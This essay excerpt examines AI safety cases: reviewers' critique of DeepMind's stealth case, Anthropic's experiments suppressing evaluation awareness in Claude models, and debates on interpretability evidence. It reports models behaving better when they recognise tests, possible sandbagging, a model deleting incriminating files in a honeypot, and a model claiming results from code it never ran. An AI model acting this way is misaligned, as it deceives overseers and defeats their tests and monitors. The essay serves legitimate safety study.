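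Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little involvement from DeepMind. They challenged the first premise with historical counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth, so a person under ordinary oversight can do great damage without it.

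The CrowdStrike example is the stronger of the two. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, $1 billion for financial losses. Knight Capital's loss was well below that.

The reviewers found that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. For instance, DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision with such high stakes.

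DeepMind's safety case does not rely on isolating any component. Evidence from inside the model might help with the worry about sandbagging, but it would not resolve many of the other objections. DeepMind did not make clear whether "the model" includes its tools and long-term memory, which teams would use it, or how anyone would oversee them, and ablation cannot answer those questions.

The review has limits. The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, though they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it as exploratory research. They also could not see any risk analysis that DeepMind had kept private.

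### Suppressing the recognition of tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains the clearest published use of an internal intervention in an audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and it rarely misbehaved when it did. Its good behaviour in tests might therefore depend partly on recognising them. To investigate this, Anthropic suppressed internal representations linked to this recognition, which is known as evaluation awareness.

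The researchers chose 14 directions in activation space. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. One of these four directions was the model's state after a sentence about an AI undergoing testing, minus its state after a sentence about an AI having a conversation. They then pushed the model's state away from each direction at every token and repeated the tests.

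As a control, they did the same with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones, to rule out the explanation that any strong enough intervention makes the model behave worse.

One set of tests consisted of honeypots, scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong and apparently get away with it. In the table, "misaligned actions" are cases where the model took that chance.

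| Test | Unaltered model calls it a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

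On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing much less often. Suppressing the random features had a smaller effect on these remarks and produced no misaligned actions. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, saved during training, was more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions suppressed, it misbehaved on the honeypots more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

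Anthropic also ran the experiment during longer audits, in which another model plays out a scenario over many turns. Across 50 audit prompts, suppressing two of the directions increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, and the strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. The model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

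Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 avoids misaligned behaviour partly because it recognises tests, but that this does not account for all of its good behaviour. Even when the researchers suppressed this recognition most effectively, the final model did no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. They called for more realistic tests. They used the suppression to judge how far to trust their other evidence, and did not claim to have removed anything from the released model.

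### How strong is that experiment?

The random features are a useful control that many ablation studies lack. They match the chosen features in size but may differ in how much they matter on these prompts. The researchers selected four of the chosen features because they had become more active on misalignment tests over the course of training, while a random feature may have little to do with anything in a honeypot. A stricter control would have used features that are just as active on the same prompts but unrelated to testing.

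The four directions from contrasting prompts are even less well controlled, because their lengths varied and the random features matched only the strength of the other features. One of the four, which contrasts testing with conversation, produced the most detailed example on the honeypots, in which the model did its routine work and then deleted files that would have incriminated it.

It did so without any reasoning about the deletion, which Anthropic notes is unusual for a model that misbehaves without interference. The push may have put the model into a mode where it takes every action available, or it may have damaged the model's reasoning. In either case, the behaviour would be an effect of an unnatural state. The researchers had also tuned the strength of the push by hand to get the largest visible effect that left the text coherent, and they excluded garbled transcripts. Coherent text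 is fairly weak evidence that the model's judgement was intact.

Anthropic checked whether the features play a part when nobody interferes, using 1,000 responses from the earlier version of the model. Among the responses that did not mention testing, the activity of four features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This is the right kind of check for a hidden pathway because it uses only natural activity. But the correlation was weak, and it does not establish cause, so the features may accompany some other cause of good behaviour.

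An auditor also can't infer from the 8–9% figure how often the model would misbehave if it had no idea it was in a test. The model may represent the idea of a test in several places, and the experiments suppressed only one direction at a time, so the others could have stayed active. In that case, the true rate would be higher. If suppressing a direction damaged the model's judgement in other ways, the true rate would be lower. The zeros are uncertain too. If the 100 honeypots were a random sample of such scenarios, finding no misaligned actions among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

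### What later audits report

Anthropic has continued to look for evaluation awareness inside its models. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes a further suppression test on a later model. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely to distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

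Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a different method in its section on model internals. A natural language autoencoder describes the model's internal state at one token in words. A Claude-based investigator reads these descriptions alongside the transcript and looks for places where they differ from what the model wrote.

In one case the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. The description of its internal state at that point contained the words "never actually ran it in the session". In another case the model handled a long emotional support conversation well, while the descriptions of its internal state referred to a graded exercise that nobody had mentioned. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns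 it found a sign of significant misalignment.

These are readings, and the section reports no test in which the researchers suppressed a state to see whether the behaviour changed. A reading avoids most of the problems of ablation because it doesn't change the model. But like the logit lens, it doesn't show what later layers do with the information. The description also comes from another trained network, which can be wrong. All the readings in this section came from an early version of the model, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged.

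This problem became obvious with the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a judge model decided that the internal readings showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. The objection is fair, because the judge's score already includes the causal claim that awareness shaped a choice, and readings alone can't establish that. A suppression test with good controls would be one way to try.

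Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about catastrophic risk from misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. One of the four lines of support for the latter claim is the company's alignment assessment, which could include evidence from inside a model. None of the eight claims is about a component, such as a claim that disabling part of a model has made it safe. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

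### Does finding a component tell you where to edit?

A developer who wants to disable an ability has to decide which part of the model to change. The natural plan is to find the component that produces the behaviour and edit it. Research on factual knowledge gave early evidence that this plan may fail.

Meng and colleagues used their noise-based method, causal tracing, to find where a model recalls a fact. The method pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network. They also showed that editing the weights of such a layer could replace the fact with a new one. The two results seemed to confirm each other.

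In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing results with edit success for individual facts, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects. They found almost no such relation. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing found no sign of the fact, and the choice of layer predicted success far better than the tracing result did. When they changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, they found some relation, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

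Later work helps explain this. Results from Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact, and results from Li and Janson suggest that the noise used in tracing distorts which layers seem to matter.

Localisation can still help with editing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing which components to change when removing or replacing facts. The edits were fragile when components were chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Changing the components that look up facts about a subject produced edits that held up better when the researchers asked for the fact in another format, and that were harder to undo by retraining.

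For the hypothetical claim about C, an ablation result is therefore a poor substitute for testing the edited model. The developer should expect an edit to stop X on the prompts that guided it. But if the edit missed the mechanism, X may return when someone rephrases the request or trains the model a little further, and success on the original prompts does not rule that out. Hase and colleagues were inserting new facts, which is easier than proving that a model has lost an ability.

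### Can evidence from inside a model fill the gap?

Some researchers think safety cases will need such evidence whatever its faults. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They argue that governments increasingly want evidence of properties that behavioural tests cannot establish, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none, so in the earlier calculation that record is equally likely either way.

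They accept that behavioural tests are enough for many purposes, including limits on bias and showing that an ability is present, but they think claims of absence require evidence from inside the model. One example they cite is linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. In one study, probes caught 95–99% of strategically deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without them. That result is harder to interpret because the losing team also had no access to the data.

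Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that mechanistic evidence can be fragile and that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap alone. They cite work in which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes and steering with autoencoder features was unreliable. They therefore ask for a limited pilot, in which developers who already give outside evaluators early access to models would extend that access to three kinds of evidence: linear probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. They also want legal texts to limit the weight that behavioural evidence can carry.

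Their own standard is hard for interventions to meet. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the inference to the claim. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's suppression test without access to the model's internal states, so conclusions based on that test are fragile in the first sense. The claim that disabling C removed X is fragile in the second sense until the developer addresses the defeaters.

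They nevertheless rate ablation at three points out of four as evidence about hidden objectives and behavioural tests at one, which seems generous to ablation. Both also worked on the study that treats ablations as doses, in which the usual methods delivered very different doses to the same neurons. If a pilot required "activation patching" without specifying the replacement values, nobody could compare the results.

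Neel Nanda, who studied self-repair with Rushing, is more pessimistic about interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests are likely to detect deception in highly capable systems with high reliability. Researchers can't show that their tools have found everything important in a model, so a search that finds no deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

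The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since neither treats interpretability as sufficient. They leave open how much a second imperfect check adds to the first. Suppose behavioural tests miss a deceptive model 20% of the time and an internal check also misses it 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both checks fail together 4% of the time. If both checks always miss the same models, the figure stays at 20% and the second check adds nothing. Internal evidence is therefore useful to the extent that its failures have different causes from those of behavioural tests, and nobody has measured this for the models that matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

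Specialists in safety assurance would ask for more than either kind of test. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that begin when the model is finished and infer safety from a failure to find problems. On this view, a developer who worries about ability X should start earlier, for instance by changing the training so that the model is less likely to acquire X. Disabling a component afterwards could then be an extra precaution rather than the only support for the safety claim.

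Some reviewers of DeepMind's case have since proposed a test that suits evidence from isolated components well. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) point out that every safety argument relies on simplifications that are strictly false. They ask decision-makers to identify them and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. An ablation result usually relies on the simplification that the rest of the model stays as it was. That may be true enough when searching for the heads that matter most on one task. To support a claim that a model can no longer help with a weapon, the simplification must hold on inputs nobody has tried and after any later changes the developer makes.
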